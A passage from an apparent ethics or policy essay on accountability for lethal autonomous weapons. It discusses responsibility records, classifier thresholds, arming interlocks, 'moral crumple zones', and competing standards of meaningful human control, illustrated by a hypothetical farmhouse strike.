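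The "nobody" in the last row is normal for this kind of weapon. Under the Chair's understanding of paragraph 25, a weapon counts as LAWS because the system picks the individual object from a category. Since the machine does part of what Sari calls target verification, the record should include the image and the score so that people can check the machine's part afterwards.

The threshold row shows the most serious problem. The contractor's testers knew about crane lorries and the planning officer knew about the quarry, but nobody knew about both. If the programme office had attached the test report to the mission file, the planning officer could have excluded the quarry from the box. Blaming the watch officer, who had a recall button but no picture of the target area, would make that officer a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

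The last column also guards against token owners, since an organisation could fill the second column with the names of junior staff who sign whatever they receive. If a named person lacked the power to change the setting or the information to judge it, the record should show that, and the buyer should look for the person who had both.

Before launch, staff should complete every row except the one for the engagement, because people who fill in the rows afterwards will know how the mission ended. An interlock can help by preventing the munition from arming if a field is empty or the classifier has been updated since its last approval, both of which can be measured.

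Several signs suggest that an interlock is hiding a delegation:

- No named person owns the threshold.
- An operator can't explain the profile in plain words, including what else might match it.
- The error rates are in a document that the commander has never seen.
- Two offices each believe that the other one checked the training labels.
- The record gives "the system" as the author of a choice that somebody made before launch.

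A reviewer can check for the last three in an afternoon by separately asking each person in the record who would be answerable if the munition hit a bus. If each names someone else, nobody meets the tracing condition.

Suppose that in the farmhouse case, someone responsible for the threshold chose it knowingly. Suppose also that the officer who launched the munition knew an unlisted radar might switch on near a house and accepted that risk for stated reasons. People then judged the risk and can answer for it, although nobody judged that particular strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could count this as meaningful human control if the munition would also have responded to the farmhouse as those people wanted. Lieblich would not, because nobody exercised discretion at the time of the attack. If nobody chose the threshold knowingly and the officer never considered houses, the strike fails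 both standards, even if a human wrote the entire rule.
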